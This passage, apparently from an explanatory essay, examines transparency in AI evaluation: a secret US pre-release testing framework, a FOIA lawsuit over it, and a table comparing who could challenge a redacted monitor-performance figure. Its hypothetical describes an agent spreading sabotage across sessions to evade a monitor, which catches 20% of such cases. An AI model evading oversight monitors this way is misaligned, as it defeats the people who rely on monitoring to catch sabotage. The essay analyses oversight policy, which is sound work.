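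The AI Office should know more than the public, even though a company might object that sending full reports to Brussels creates one more place from which they could leak. To reduce that risk, the office should protect its files well, and perhaps the company should show it the most sensitive details only on the company's own premises.

### An American framework that nobody may read

In August 2026 the White House met leading AI companies to discuss a voluntary framework for testing new models before release. The tests concern cybersecurity risks, and the government asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor. Politico's sources said the tests would apply only to the top American models, not to cheaper ones.

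The administration decided not to publish the framework. According to a news report quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, only the companies taking part can read it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. The secrecy excludes the public, independent researchers and any smaller developer that isn't taking part. It can't be meant to keep the framework from rivals in general, because the companies that can read it compete with each other.

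Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the institute, objected that the government's evaluations are secret too. If companies built models with dangerous abilities and governments used them, the public wouldn't know. It also can't judge whether the tests are relevant or good, or tell who helped write them. Authorship matters because companies that help write a test may steer it towards what their models already do well.

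A columnist at Semafor agreed that the secrecy doesn't inspire confidence, but argued that there isn't much to hide yet. He wrote that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that aviation took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become as safe as it is. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government a head start in understanding what new models can do. Some of what it learns would help with cyberattacks or defence, and the government would want to keep that private anyway.

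His argument justifies withholding some test results. Publishing a list of the systems a new model can break into would be dangerous until their owners fix them. But the government could publish what kinds of abilities it tests for, who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly. If its methods are still immature, attackers would learn little from a general description, and outside experts could help improve the methods.

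After the government shut down Claude Fable 5 that summer, a company may feel that it has to submit its models even though submission is voluntary, so the consequences of a bad result matter. Others also can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to everyone.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September, the government released a first batch of 132 pages, with nearly everything of substance redacted. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, received a copy and found little in it except that two senior White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, called rules known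 only to a few powerful people "fertile ground for corruption" and for avoidable mistakes. She expected to agree with the government soon on a schedule for releasing more records.

### Who could challenge one missing figure?

Suppose a company tests its internal monitor with planted sabotage. The monitor catches 80% of it overall, but only 20% when an agent spreads the sabotage over several sessions. The company writes publicly that its monitor "catches most sabotage" and removes the passage with the 20% figure, citing security.

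| Arrangement | Who outside the company sees the figure | Who can challenge the redaction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's terms at Anthropic | METR, if its review covers the monitor | METR, by arguing with Anthropic and telling readers that the redaction mattered |
| Transluce's terms at OpenAI | Transluce, if its review covers the monitor | Transluce, by appealing to executives and the Safety and Security Committee |
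| California's SB 53 | Nobody, unless the attorney general investigates | The attorney general, in court |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | The auditor, if the audit covers the monitor | The auditor can question it, but the state would have to enforce the law |
| The EU's code of practice | The AI Office, if the company includes the figure in its report | The Commission, which can demand more information and impose fines |
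| The unpublished US framework | Government testers, if they ask for it | Nobody outside the government and the company, unless the figure enters government records |

Anthropic has a fair security argument for hiding how an agent could evade its monitor. Its argument for publishing only the reassuring 80% figure is much weaker, because it could disclose that the monitor does far worse on some kinds of sabotage without naming them. Only someone who knows about the 20% figure can object to its omission. METR might know, but it needs Anthropic's goodwill for its next review. California's attorney general doesn't depend on that goodwill, but would probably never hear of the figure.

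The European Commission is formally in the best position, because it can read the full report and punish a company for misleading it. But its officials would still have to notice that an average hides a serious weakness. Even if they did, and got the company to improve the monitor, the public might never learn that the original claim was misleading.

Under the American framework, the figure might never come up, because the tests cover what a model can do in a cyberattack, not how well a company monitors its own agents. If the figure entered a government file, any member of the public could request the file and sue over a refusal, and a judge could read the withheld passage in private. But the Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for trade secrets and national security, and the person suing would have to argue without seeing the figure.
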